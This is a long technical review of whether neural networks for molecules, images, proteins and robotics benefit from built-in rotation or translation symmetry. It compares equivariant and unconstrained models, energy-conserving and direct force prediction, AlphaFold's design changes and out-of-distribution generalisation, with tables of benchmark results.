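AllScAIP won on a task that pulls groups of molecules apart or pushes them together, with an average energy error of 10 meV, compared with 110 for eSEN and 138 for the medium UMA. This is probably because AllScAIP's attention connects every atom to every other, whereas eSEN and UMA pass messages only between nearby atoms. In Qu and colleagues' own tests, removing this attention increased the errors most for biomolecules, the largest structures. The ranking is therefore good evidence that modelling long-range interactions helps, but little evidence about whether models need built-in rotation symmetry.

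DPA4-Pro, an equivariant model, has also improved on UMA with much less training. On OMol25 molecules with chemical compositions unlike those in the training data, its energy error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.14 for the medium UMA. DPA4-Pro has 25 million parameters and took 8,829 GPU-hours to train, less than a tenth of UMA's total, although UMA's training also covered other kinds of chemistry. The comparison did not include AllScAIP or PET.

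### What broken symmetry does to a crystal

A model with good average scores can still give strange results in particular calculations. Bigi and colleagues show this with titanium. At high temperature, titanium atoms form a body-centred cubic crystal, with an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. This arrangement is stable only because of the atoms' thermal motion. Geometry optimisation leaves out that motion, and without it a hexagonal arrangement is more stable.

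In a perfect cubic crystal, the forces on each atom cancel by symmetry and the stress is equal along all three axes. An equivariant potential reproduces this exactly, so a crystal that starts cubic stays cubic during optimisation, even though that arrangement is unstable. PET's stress differed slightly between axes, which was enough to make the crystal deform until it was close to a different, stable arrangement called face-centred cubic. When optimisation started from the stable hexagonal crystal, PET distorted it only slightly.

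Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. It may help a researcher looking for stable structures, because the potential moves the crystal out of an unstable one, but a researcher studying the high-temperature phase would get results for the wrong crystal. Averaging over rotations only delayed the change. Removing the parts of the predicted forces and stress that would break the cubic symmetry prevented it, and the phonon calculation then correctly showed that the crystal was unstable.

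To find out how common such changes are, Bigi and colleagues optimised 256,963 crystal structures with PET, once with forces derived from the energy and once with forces that PET predicts directly. They then used software to check whether each crystal had kept its original symmetry, within a set tolerance for atomic positions.

| Tolerance | Symmetry kept, forces derived from energy | Symmetry kept, forces predicted directly |
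|---|---|---|
| 0.01 Å | 70% | 16% |
| 0.1 Å | 88% | 81% |

Most of the distortions with directly predicted forces were therefore tiny. Averaging over rotations and inversion also raised the 16 per cent to 77 per cent. Many researchers could use the looser tolerance, but an automated program with the stricter tolerance might set up its next calculation for the wrong structure. At 0.1 Å, 12 per cent of the crystals lost their symmetry even with forces derived from the energy. Some of those crystals may have been unstable to begin with, like cubic titanium.

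### Energy conservation is a separate constraint

Predicting forces directly, as PET can, makes the model run two to three times faster because it avoids differentiating the energy. But the predicted forces may then not correspond to any energy function.

A potential can respect rotation and still have this fault. Suppose the first atom in the two-atom example is fixed, and a model predicts the correct pull on the second atom plus a small sideways push of 0.1, always anticlockwise. If the pair turns, the push turns with it, so the forces are equivariant under rotation in the plane. But moving the second atom once anticlockwise around the first, at a distance of 3, adds 0.1 × 2π × 3, or about 1.9 units of energy, even though the atom ends up where it started. In a simulation, this energy would appear as heat with no physical source.

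Forces derived from an energy, called conservative forces, cannot do this because the energy depends only on the atoms' positions. The next table gives phonon errors on Matbench Discovery for potentials with and without each constraint. PET's direct result comes from Bigi and colleagues.

| | Forces derived from energy | Forces predicted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant design | eSEN: 0.170 | EquiformerV2: 1.771 |
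| Learned rotation symmetry | PET: 0.119; Orb v3: 0.210 | Orb v2: 1.734; PET: 0.197 |

These models differ in other ways, including their training data, but conservation matters more here than built-in rotation symmetry. EquiformerV2 has an F1 of 0.917, close to eSEN's, but ranks 42nd out of 49 overall because of its phonon error. The 41 models above it all derive forces from an energy. The forces PET predicts directly are an exception to the pattern, but the forces it derives from an energy still do better.

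### Why training does not fix directly predicted forces

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, simulated liquid water with a version of PET that predicted forces directly. Its forces were close to conservative, deviating by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the water still heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond. At that rate, water at room temperature would reach its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. Water simulated with Orb v2, which was not trained on this water data, heated up about ten times faster. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), which introduced eSEN, also reports significant energy drift in simulations with directly predicted forces.

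Learned rotation symmetry causes less trouble than learned energy conservation because users can detect and correct its errors by rotating the input. No similar transformation exists for energy conservation, which constrains how forces change as atoms move. If a small movement of atom A changes the force on atom B, a small movement of B must change the force on A by a matching amount. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, so 4,005 pairs of such changes must match. Data augmentation cannot teach this rule, and checking it during training takes too much computation.

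A thermostat, a routine that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady, can hide the heating without removing its cause. When Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti applied a strong thermostat to each atom separately, the average temperature was right but the molecules diffused about five times more slowly. A thermostat that adjusted all the speeds together disturbed the motion less, but with Orb v2 it left the hydrogen atoms 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. With the PET model trained on water, the hydrogen atoms were only 4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms only 10 degrees too hot.

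These problems should shrink as potentials become more accurate, because the true forces are conservative. But developers can already benefit from the speed of direct prediction. Both eSEN and the 730-million-parameter PET were trained first to predict forces directly and then to derive them from the energy, which saved training time. Simulations can also use direct forces for most steps and correct them with conservative ones. For water, a correction every eighth step gave results almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation and took only about 20 per cent longer than using direct forces alone.

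## Why did image recognition and protein prediction drop built-in symmetries?

Both fields switched to general-purpose transformers mainly because these were easier to scale and could handle more kinds of input. Dropping the built-in symmetries also reduced accuracy only slightly once there was plenty of training data. Neither switch shows that dropping a symmetry by itself improves accuracy, because the training data, the objective or the size of the model usually changed at the same time. Researchers have put symmetry back into some newer models.

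Researchers stopped building translation symmetry into image networks and rotation symmetry into protein models. Translation is only roughly a symmetry of photographs, since an object can move out of the frame, but rotation is an exact symmetry of a protein's shape.

### The Vision Transformer

Until 2020 the best image classifiers were convolutional networks, such as ResNet. Convolution builds in translation symmetry and the assumption that nearby pixels matter most. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which builds in much less of either. A typical ViT cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, using the same weights for all of them. It then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and its attention layers let each patch use information from every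 other patch.

Moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, so the network has no exact translation symmetry. At the start of training, the position vectors did not indicate which patches were neighbours. The network learned the layout of a picture from data, and by the end of training neighbouring patches had similar vectors, as did patches in the same row or column.

This learning took many examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on parts of JFT-300M, Google's collection of 303 million labelled images. A small ViT was much less accurate than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but more accurate when trained on 90 million or more. On the full collection, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

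The experiment compares two designs that differ in more than translation symmetry, though. ViT also lets distant parts of a picture interact from the first layer, and the basic ResNet design dated from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional design. After training on a larger data set, the new networks matched or outperformed similarly sized Swin Transformers, a popular kind of vision transformer.

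In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues then trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. The table compares the best NFNet with transformers that other teams trained on a similar collection of 3 billion images. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, and compute is in core-hours on the same type of Google chip.

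| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimated) |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimated) |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimated) |

NFNets suit this chip particularly well, so the comparison may favour them slightly, but convolution was clearly not holding the network back. Smith and colleagues see the result as support for the bitter lesson, because data and compute mattered more than architecture. It supports a milder lesson than Sutton's. He argued that built-in knowledge eventually becomes a handicap, whereas here it stopped making much difference. Transformers kept a practical advantage, since similar components can process both pictures and text.

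### Why convolutional networks are not fully shift-equivariant

Convolutional networks have less translation symmetry than their design suggests. Cohen and Welling's proof covers a single convolutional layer and whole-pixel shifts. A complete network also contains layers that reduce resolution, and these can break the symmetry.

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and a layer keeps every second pixel, starting with the first. The output is 0, 0, 0. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1. This effect is called aliasing. A grid too coarse for a fine pattern records a false, coarser pattern, which changes in the wrong way when the picture moves. Functions like ReLU also cause aliasing, because they put sharp corners into smooth signals. A pixel grid cannot represent a sharp corner exactly, so the result depends on where the pixels fall.

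Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how closely 410 trained image classifiers respect symmetries. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network's output departs from what equivariance requires as a transformation of the input begins. A classifier's output should not change when the image shifts, so its Lie derivative for shifts should be zero. By the chain rule, the total error is the sum of contributions from each layer, which shows where the network breaks the symmetry.

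In convolutional networks, reducing the resolution and applying functions like ReLU caused much of the translation error. In transformers, cutting the picture into patches contributed the most. More accurate classifiers had lower translation errors, and at equal accuracy the two kinds of network did not differ significantly. Some trained transformers were therefore more translation-equivariant than many convolutional networks. Results for rotation and shearing were similar.

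Blurring a ResNet's features before reducing their resolution, a well-known architectural fix that removes the finest patterns, lowered its equivariance error. Larger models, more data and better training methods often lowered the error more. One of these methods mixes pictures together during training, which has no obvious connection with shifts. Better training may therefore improve both accuracy and equivariance, so the correlation between them does not show that equivariance makes classifiers accurate. All the networks were also less equivariant on medical images, which look unlike the training photographs, and the error rose by a similar amount for both kinds of network.

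Gruver and colleagues then tried a task where rotation symmetry clearly matters, recognising handwritten digits turned to any angle. A large transformer pretrained on other images misclassified 1.14 per cent of the digits. This beat several rotation-equivariant networks, including Cohen and Welling's at 2.28 per cent, but the best equivariant network misclassified only 0.68 per cent.

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a broken symmetry. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) removed almost all aliasing from the XCiT transformer and replaced the parts that depend on absolute position. They tested the models with shifts that wrap around the edges of the image.

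| Model | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by a random half-pixel-grid shift | Accuracy under the worst shift on that grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

The repair required more computation and made no useful difference to ordinary accuracy, but it nearly eliminated the harm an adversary could do by choosing the shift. The repaired model was also more robust than similar models to realistic shifts, which don't wrap the picture around its edges.

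Michaeli and Soudry state that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks, which seems to contradict Gruver and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gruver and colleagues compare networks of equal accuracy. Either way, neither kind of network has exact translation symmetry in its standard form.

### Putting symmetry back to save computation

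If a network learns a symmetry without having it built in, an engineer may be able to use that symmetry to make the network faster. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) argue this for mirror images in *Flopping for FLOPs*. A photograph and its mirror image almost always show the same kind of object, and networks tend to learn this from data.

Half of the features in their networks stay the same when the picture is mirrored, and half change sign. A linear layer cannot mix the two types without breaking the symmetry, so all the weights between them must be zero. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications, while the mirror-equivariant version has two separate 500-by-500 blocks and performs half a million. As the networks grew, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones with about half the computation.

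Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, extended the method to quarter turns as well as reflections, a group of eight transformations. The features now fall into five types. Four types hold an eighth of the features each, and the fifth holds the remaining half in pairs that turn together. The number of multiplications in a linear layer falls to

4 × (1/8)² + 2 × (1/4)² = 3/16

of the original. The next table shows results for a large ViT trained on ImageNet. The "half-equivariant" version has equivariant layers in its first half and ordinary layers in its second, while the invariant version discards all information about orientation halfway through.

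| Model | Operations per picture | Pictures per second | Accuracy | Change on rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 168 billion | 569 | 84.6% | −12.6 points |
| Invariant | 104 billion | 657 | 84.7% | 0.0 points |
| Half-equivariant | 102 billion | 660 | 85.0% | −13.4 points |

The half-equivariant model was the most accurate on ordinary photographs but lost accuracy when they were rotated. Photographs are usually upright, so orientation is useful information, and a fully invariant classifier discards it. The invariant model scored 0.3 points lower on upright photographs, but rotation did not reduce its accuracy.

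Operations fell by 39 per cent, but speed rose by only 16 per cent, because GPUs process small blocks of weights less efficiently than large ones. This loss of efficiency shrinks as networks grow. In a speed test of an untrained network with the dimensions of a 22-billion-parameter ViT, making every layer equivariant raised speed by a factor of 3.5. In molecular models, by contrast, equivariance tends to slow the network down.

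Nordström and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the symmetry or from having fewer weights. They kept the sparse layers but replaced the first layer with an unconstrained one, which breaks the symmetry. A medium-sized model's accuracy fell from 83.0 to 82.4 per cent, so symmetry made the sparse design somewhat more accurate. All this training used ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and the advantage remains untested with billions.

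Other teams report larger gains in accuracy, but their comparisons are harder to interpret. *REViT-v2* (2026) extends the equivariant vision transformer that Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) introduced in *REViT*. With 18 million parameters, it reached 79.3 per cent on ImageNet, against 72.1 per cent for an unconstrained ViT with 22 million parameters, trained with data augmentation. Plain ViTs depend heavily on careful training when ImageNet is their only training data, so part of this gap may come from how the baseline was trained. The same paper cuts operations 21-fold on rotated digits by restricting attention to small windows, but it compares against an earlier equivariant design, not an ordinary transformer. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) also reports higher accuracy from making standard vision transformers strictly equivariant.

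For three-dimensional data, *Platonic Transformers* (2025) computes attention in reference frames related by the rotations of a Platonic solid. This gives approximate rotation equivariance with the same amount of computation as a standard transformer.

### How AlphaFold 2 handles rotation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes with a median error of 0.96 Å in a blind test, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 works.

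The first and larger part of the network, the trunk, compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins and builds a table with an entry for every pair of residues. It updates each pair's entry using third residues, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. A protein's sequence has no orientation, so rotation symmetry matters only in the second part, the structure module, which places the residues in space.

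The structure module gives each residue a position and a set of axes of its own. It then uses invariant point attention, which works as follows:

1. Each residue produces several points in its own coordinates, such as "1 Å ahead of me".
2. The module converts these points into shared coordinates and measures the distances between points from different residues.
3. Residues whose points lie close together pay more attention to each other.
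4. Each residue converts the points it receives back into its own coordinates.

For example, suppose two residues at (0, 0) and (3, 0) both face along the x-axis. The module places a point 1 Å ahead of the first, at (1, 0), and another 1 Å behind the second, at (2, 0). These points are 1 Å apart. Turning the protein by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 1) and (0, 2), still 1 Å apart, so the attention stays the same. The module then moves and turns each residue relative to its own axes, so the predicted structure rotates with the starting one.

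The training loss also respects the symmetry. It aligns each predicted residue with the true one and measures how far the other atoms are from their correct positions, so the protein's overall orientation doesn't affect the loss.

### What AlphaFold 3 removed and kept

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small drug-like molecules. Residue axes suit amino acids but are awkward for arbitrary molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the structure module with a diffusion model that works directly on atomic coordinates. The model learns to remove random noise from known structures, and it predicts a structure by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

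The diffusion model has no residue axes, invariant point attention or other equivariant processing, and it learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated examples. The team had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of dropping built-in symmetry, but the complexity they removed included more than rotation symmetry.

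AlphaFold 3 kept the table of residue pairs, extended it to other molecules, and left the 48 blocks that process it largely unchanged, so the network still has a strong geometric bias. It dropped rotation symmetry only at the stage that turns a detailed description of pairwise relations into coordinates, after much of the difficult computation is done.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessors on proteins and their complexes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the symmetry, because other parts of the system changed too. The model was trained to generate possible structures instead of predicting a single one. The team also simplified the processing of related sequences, trained on more kinds of molecule, and added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold to the training data. They added these predicted structures because the diffusion model tended to generate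 false, orderly shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

### SimpleFold and Pearl

Apple's SimpleFold (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removes much more. It uses standard transformer blocks throughout, with no table of pairs, triangle updates or comparison with related sequences. It generates structures by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, and learns rotation symmetry from rotated examples. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy of its largest version, which has 3 billion parameters, as competitive with leading models. A version with only 100 million parameters achieved about 90 per cent of the largest one's performance.

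A plain transformer can therefore learn to predict how proteins fold, and do it well, but SimpleFold relied on other models to do so. The largest version trained on about 9 million structures predicted by other models, plus experimental ones. The smaller versions trained on about 2 million structures, of which only about 160,000 were experimental. Public collections of predicted structures come largely from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use equivariant architectures, so built-in symmetry helped produce the data SimpleFold learned from. SimpleFold also gets its description of each protein sequence from ESM2, a separate 3-billion-parameter model trained on protein sequences.

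*Pearl* (2025), by contrast, uses a diffusion model with built-in rotation equivariance to predict how small molecules bind to proteins. It produced accurate and physically valid structures for 85.2 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 84.7 per cent on another, significantly more than AlphaFold 3. But its training also used large amounts of synthetic data and introduced the training material in planned stages.

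| Model | Rotation symmetry when placing atoms | Objective | Training structures besides experimental ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | built in | predict one structure | the most reliable of about 350,000 of its own predictions |
| AlphaFold 3 | learned | diffusion | predictions by an earlier AlphaFold |
| SimpleFold (largest version) | learned | flow matching | about 9 million predictions by other models |
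| Pearl | built in | diffusion | large-scale synthetic data |

These models differ from each other in more than symmetry, so AlphaFold 3's improvement on AlphaFold 2 is weak evidence against built-in symmetry, and Pearl's improvement on AlphaFold 3 is equally weak evidence for it.

### Why generators can tolerate broken symmetry

A model that generates molecules does not need to produce every orientation equally often. Suppose one generator produces water molecules upright 90 per cent of the time and upside down 10 per cent, while another produces each orientation half the time. Both produce water equally often, and a chemist can turn the molecule afterwards. Ding and Hofmann (2025), in *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment*, make the general argument that only the total probability over all orientations matters.

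Earlier molecule generators without built-in symmetry had done worse than equivariant ones. Ding and Hofmann trained a small network to rotate each molecule into an orientation that makes it easy to compress and reconstruct, then trained an ordinary diffusion model on the aligned molecules. This model matched leading equivariant generators in quality and produced molecules faster. Alignment resembles canonicalisation, except that the network learns the standard pose. The result shows that a generator does not need an equivariant architecture, though reducing the variety of orientations still helped.

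In the essay *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi, who studies molecular modelling, expects diffusion models to abandon built-in rotation symmetry but thinks it remains useful for predicting forces and other molecular properties. If a diffusion model gives different results for two orientations of the same noisy input, the difference may do no harm as long as both results are plausible molecules. The noisy intermediate structures have no physical meaning, so physical constraints on them matter less. A force, in contrast, has one correct value for each arrangement of atoms, and a simulation needs the energy to vary smoothly as the atoms move.

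Joshi also argues that transformers are more practical because equivariant networks run slowly on GPUs. With the same computing budget, a transformer can make many more passes through the data. These extra passes help diffusion models by showing them each example at many levels of noise.

The argument is stronger for inventing new molecules than for predicting the shape of a known protein. Many different molecules can be acceptable, but a protein usually has one main shape, so a plausible prediction can still be wrong. AlphaFold 3 reduces this problem by generating several structures and ranking them by its confidence scores. Pearl's results suggest that diffusion models can work without built-in symmetry, though removing it doesn't necessarily improve them.

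Joshi records several replies, and some changed his mind:

- Tim Duignan of Orbital Materials, which develops the Orb potentials, argued that a model can learn a smooth energy without equivariant features. Joshi accepted that this might be possible. PET's later success with learned rotation symmetry and energy-derived forces supports Duignan.
- Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam pointed to experiments in which equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi replied that compute or running time would be a more practical basis for comparison. This matters because equivariant networks often use each parameter in more calculations.
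- Mark Neumann, also of Orbital Materials, noted that the choice of data set can change the conclusion of a scaling study.
- Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto described transformers that write out molecules and crystals as plain text. Joshi thinks this more general approach might win in the long run, although he favours diffusion for now.

Joshi's prediction about forces was therefore too strong if it meant that a good potential needs built-in rotation symmetry. His underlying point still holds, because a user can ignore the orientation of a generated molecule but not the direction of a force.

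### When the answer has a direction

Protein flexibility also has a direction. Part of a protein may swing like a hinge, moving much more one way than another. *Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (Viliuga, Seute and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackFlip-2, which predicts this motion from a protein's structure. For each residue, it outputs a covariance matrix, a small table of how far the residue tends to move in each direction.

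Suppose a residue's movement in two dimensions has a variance of 4 along the x-axis and 1 along the y-axis. Rotating the protein by 90 degrees swaps these variances. Their total is still 5, so an invariant model can predict how much the residue moves. But the model must give the same covariance matrix for both orientations. If the orientations are equally common, its best compromise is to predict equal variance along both axes, which loses the directional information the user wanted.

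DynaProt, an earlier model, has this limitation. BackFlip-2 avoids it with little added complexity by using AlphaFold 2's invariant point attention to predict the matrix relative to each residue's own axes, then rotating the matrix into the protein's coordinates. Viliuga and colleagues found that equivariance was "crucial" for capturing directional motion. Their main data set covers only 1,390 proteins, so the model had few examples from which to learn the symmetry.

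BackFlip-2 matched the accuracy of AlphaFlow, a much larger model that generates many structures of the same protein, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. Most of the speedup comes from predicting the motion directly instead of generating structures and measuring how they differ. The failure of an invariant output is also weak evidence of what an unconstrained model trained on rotated copies could do.

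## Does built-in symmetry help on cases unlike the training data?

Built-in symmetry can guarantee that a model is as accurate on a rotated case as on the original, but not that it will be accurate on a new material, a new robot or a higher speed. Researchers call all of these cases out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. A shift along the orbit puts a familiar case in an unfamiliar orientation, while a shift off the orbit produces a case that no transformation in the symmetry group could make from the training data.

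### Along the orbit and off it

The two-atom example illustrates both shifts. The true energy is ½(r − 1)², where r is the distance between the atoms. Suppose that in training the second atom always lies directly to the right of the first, at a distance of 2 or 3. A rotation-invariant model could fit these examples perfectly with the straight line 1.5r − 2.5. An unconstrained model could fit them with the faulty formula ½(Δx − 1)².

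| Test pair | True energy | Invariant model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 3, lying to the right (seen in training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance 3, turned by 90 degrees (along the orbit) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Distance 5, lying to the right (off the orbit) | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The invariant model predicts the energy correctly at every angle but not for longer bonds. Rotation symmetry prevents its predictions from depending on the angle, but does not determine how the energy depends on distance. The unconstrained model happens to be right about longer bonds, but its predictions are wrong when the pair rotates.

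A short proof shows why an equivariant model's error cannot change along the orbit. Let f be the model, f* the true function and R a rotation. If both functions are equivariant, then

‖f(Rx) − f*(Rx)‖ = ‖R f(x) − R f*(x)‖ = ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖.

The first step uses equivariance, and the second uses the fact that rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. The argument requires the true function to have the symmetry, but it doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds even before training, when the model is equally inaccurate at every angle.

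### World models trained on a quarter of the orientations

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) tested this guarantee on small world models, which predict a scene's next state from its current state and an action. One task simulated pushing a T-shaped block across a table, and another involved moving synthetic point clouds in three dimensions. Wang trained the models on orientations within a 90-degree range, then evaluated them on rotated copies of test cases. An error of 1 means a model does no better than predicting that nothing will change.

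| Task | Equivariant model, all orientations | Unconstrained model, familiar orientations | Unconstrained model, worst unfamiliar orientations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, exact positions as input | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 16.2 times |
| Block, learned representation | 0.26 | 1.14 | 15.70 | 13.8 times |
| 3D point clouds, learned representation | 0.23 | 0.31 | 5.28 | 17.2 times |

The 13.8-fold increase comes from a single run, and the median over five runs was 12.7. It is also weak evidence, because even on familiar orientations that unconstrained model did worse than predicting no change. The other two rows are more convincing. In the 3D task, the unconstrained model's predictions were useful for familiar orientations but useless for unfamiliar ones, and the median increase over five runs was 17.2-fold, with a range from 8.1 to 23.2.

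Wang found a similar contrast in recordings of a real robot arm. Both models were accurate at the original orientations, with errors of 0.003 for the equivariant model and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. Rotating the data in all directions left the equivariant model's error unchanged and multiplied the other's by 11. But the recordings were rotated on a computer, so this does not show how either model would control a robot in a rotated room.

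With 512 training examples in the 3D task, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 at every orientation. The unconstrained model, which had about seven times as many parameters, had about half that error (0.22) on familiar orientations. Symmetry therefore made the equivariant model as accurate on new orientations as on familiar ones, but did not improve its accuracy on the familiar ones.

Data augmentation recovered most of this advantage when it covered every orientation. In simpler models, the unconstrained model's error grew by a factor of 67 without augmentation and 1.06 with it in two dimensions, and by factors of 951 and 1.46 in three. With full coverage and enough data, the unconstrained model's average error across all orientations fell below the equivariant model's.

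When augmentation covered only half the circle, more data and larger networks did not make up for the missing half. Wang tried up to 16 times as much data and networks with about 300 times as many parameters as the equivariant one. The error on the uncovered half rose from 30 times the error on the covered half to 49 times, partly because the error on the covered half fell faster. These results are consistent with Sutton's view that general methods can learn what designers would otherwise build in, provided the data contain it.

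Small departures from symmetry can also build up when a model chooses actions. Wang used the 3D models to plan movements that turned an object towards a target. With the plain unconstrained model, the final error was 40 per cent higher in unfamiliar orientations than in familiar ones. It was 7 per cent higher with the augmented model and unchanged with the equivariant one.

The planning program must preserve the symmetry too. If it limits the horizontal and vertical parts of a push to 1 each, a diagonal push can have length 1.41 but a sideways push only 1, so rotating the task changes which pushes are possible. With such a limit, the equivariant model's results on individual tasks changed by up to 34 degrees, although the average change was close to zero.

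These experiments used small models that ran on a laptop, and Wang built the synthetic worlds from operations that the equivariant networks could represent. The proof shows that the error would stay constant even in a world built from operations they could not represent, but the error might be larger there.

### How can a user recognise an unfamiliar case?

Rotating the input can reveal when an unconstrained model's predictions are unreliable, but this test doesn't work for an exactly equivariant model, because its predictions agree at every angle even when they are wrong.

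An alternative is to measure disagreement among several models. Wang trained five equivariant predictors on different samples of the data. Their disagreement stayed the same when a point cloud was rotated and rose by a factor of 1.54 when it was stretched into a new shape. Among five unconstrained predictors, rotation raised disagreement by a factor of 6.38 and stretching raised it by a factor of 1.71. Both responses to rotation are sensible, since rotation makes the unconstrained predictions less reliable.

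### New molecules and materials

Tests on unfamiliar chemistry show no general advantage for either built-in symmetry or scale. On *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules outside the training distribution, even the best model's average error was three times higher than on familiar molecules. Models with strong inductive bias did well on some simple properties, while chemical foundation models, which learn from large general collections of molecules, did not extrapolate strongly. Inductive bias includes much more than rotation symmetry, so these results cannot show how much the symmetry contributed.

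*Assessing zero-shot generalisation behaviour in graph-neural-network interatomic potentials* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of built-in symmetry. The researchers tested a MACE potential developed for graphene oxide on small organic molecules. They compared versions whose internal features were scalars only, scalars and vectors, or higher-order objects as well. The richer features did not systematically improve performance on the unfamiliar molecules.

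This differs from the NequIP experiments, where directional features greatly reduced errors on molecules of the same kind as the training examples. The architecture may explain part of the difference, because MACE combines several neighbours at once and so gets some information about angles even from scalars. Every version was exactly rotation-invariant, as in the NequIP control, so the test does not show how a model without the symmetry would do.

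Symmetry can help off the orbit if a new case consists of familiar parts in new orientations. Suppose three atoms form an L shape at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3), and springs like the one in the two-atom example join the first to the second and the second to the third. Rotating a single pair cannot produce this molecule, but each bond is a rotated copy of a familiar pair. A model that applies the invariant formula to each bond and adds the results correctly predicts an energy of 2 + 2 = 4, while the faulty formula gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The invariant model succeeds because it combines rotation symmetry with another inductive bias, the assumption that the total energy is a sum of local contributions.

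### New viewpoints and new robots

Robot control is harder because robots usually rely on camera images. *EquiVLA* (2026) adds rotation-equivariant components to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a test with rotated scenes, the ordinary model's success rate fell from 83.4 per cent with no rotation to 25.0 per cent at 10 degrees and almost zero at 25 degrees. The equivariant versions' success rates fell more slowly, but all the models did much worse beyond 15 degrees.

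The proof of constant error does not apply here, because the component that processes the images is only approximately equivariant. More generally, symmetry in a physical scene does not always produce symmetry in the input when that input comes from a camera. If a camera views a table at an angle from above, turning the table changes the apparent shapes of objects and which parts are visible, so the new picture is not a rotated copy of the old one.

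Replacing the robot is a shift off the orbit, since no rotation turns one arm design into another. *OXE-AugE* (2025) addressed this problem by augmenting existing training data with edited-in images of different robot arms. Policies trained with one additional robot transferred moderately well to some unseen robots. Training with a wider range of robots gave substantially higher success on all four test robots. This suggests that more varied data can help where a rotation guarantee does not apply, though the paper did not test built-in symmetry.

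### Video generators and the laws of motion

Video generators test how far scale can go without a built-in law of motion. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), an influential early study first released in 2024, found a sharp limit. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained models from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. They increased the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the models from 22 million to 310 million parameters.

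For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed lay outside that range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not steadily reduce the out-of-range error for a medium-sized model, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the training set grew.

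Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When Kang and colleagues increased the training set for this task from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible results fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

The models seemed to imitate similar training examples instead of applying a general rule. After training on fast balls and their mirror images, a model given the opening frames of a slow ball's motion could make the ball reverse direction just after those frames. The mirrored examples were physically correct, since mirroring is a true symmetry of this motion, but the training data still contained only fast balls, now moving in both directions.

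Whether a new speed lies on the orbit depends on the symmetry group. Changing the observer's velocity can turn a slow ball into a fast one, but rotating or reflecting the scene cannot. A model with that velocity symmetry built in would have a guarantee for new speeds, though not for new ball sizes. Kang and colleagues' models did not have this symmetry built in, so their results show a limit of scale in this setting and do not test built-in symmetry.

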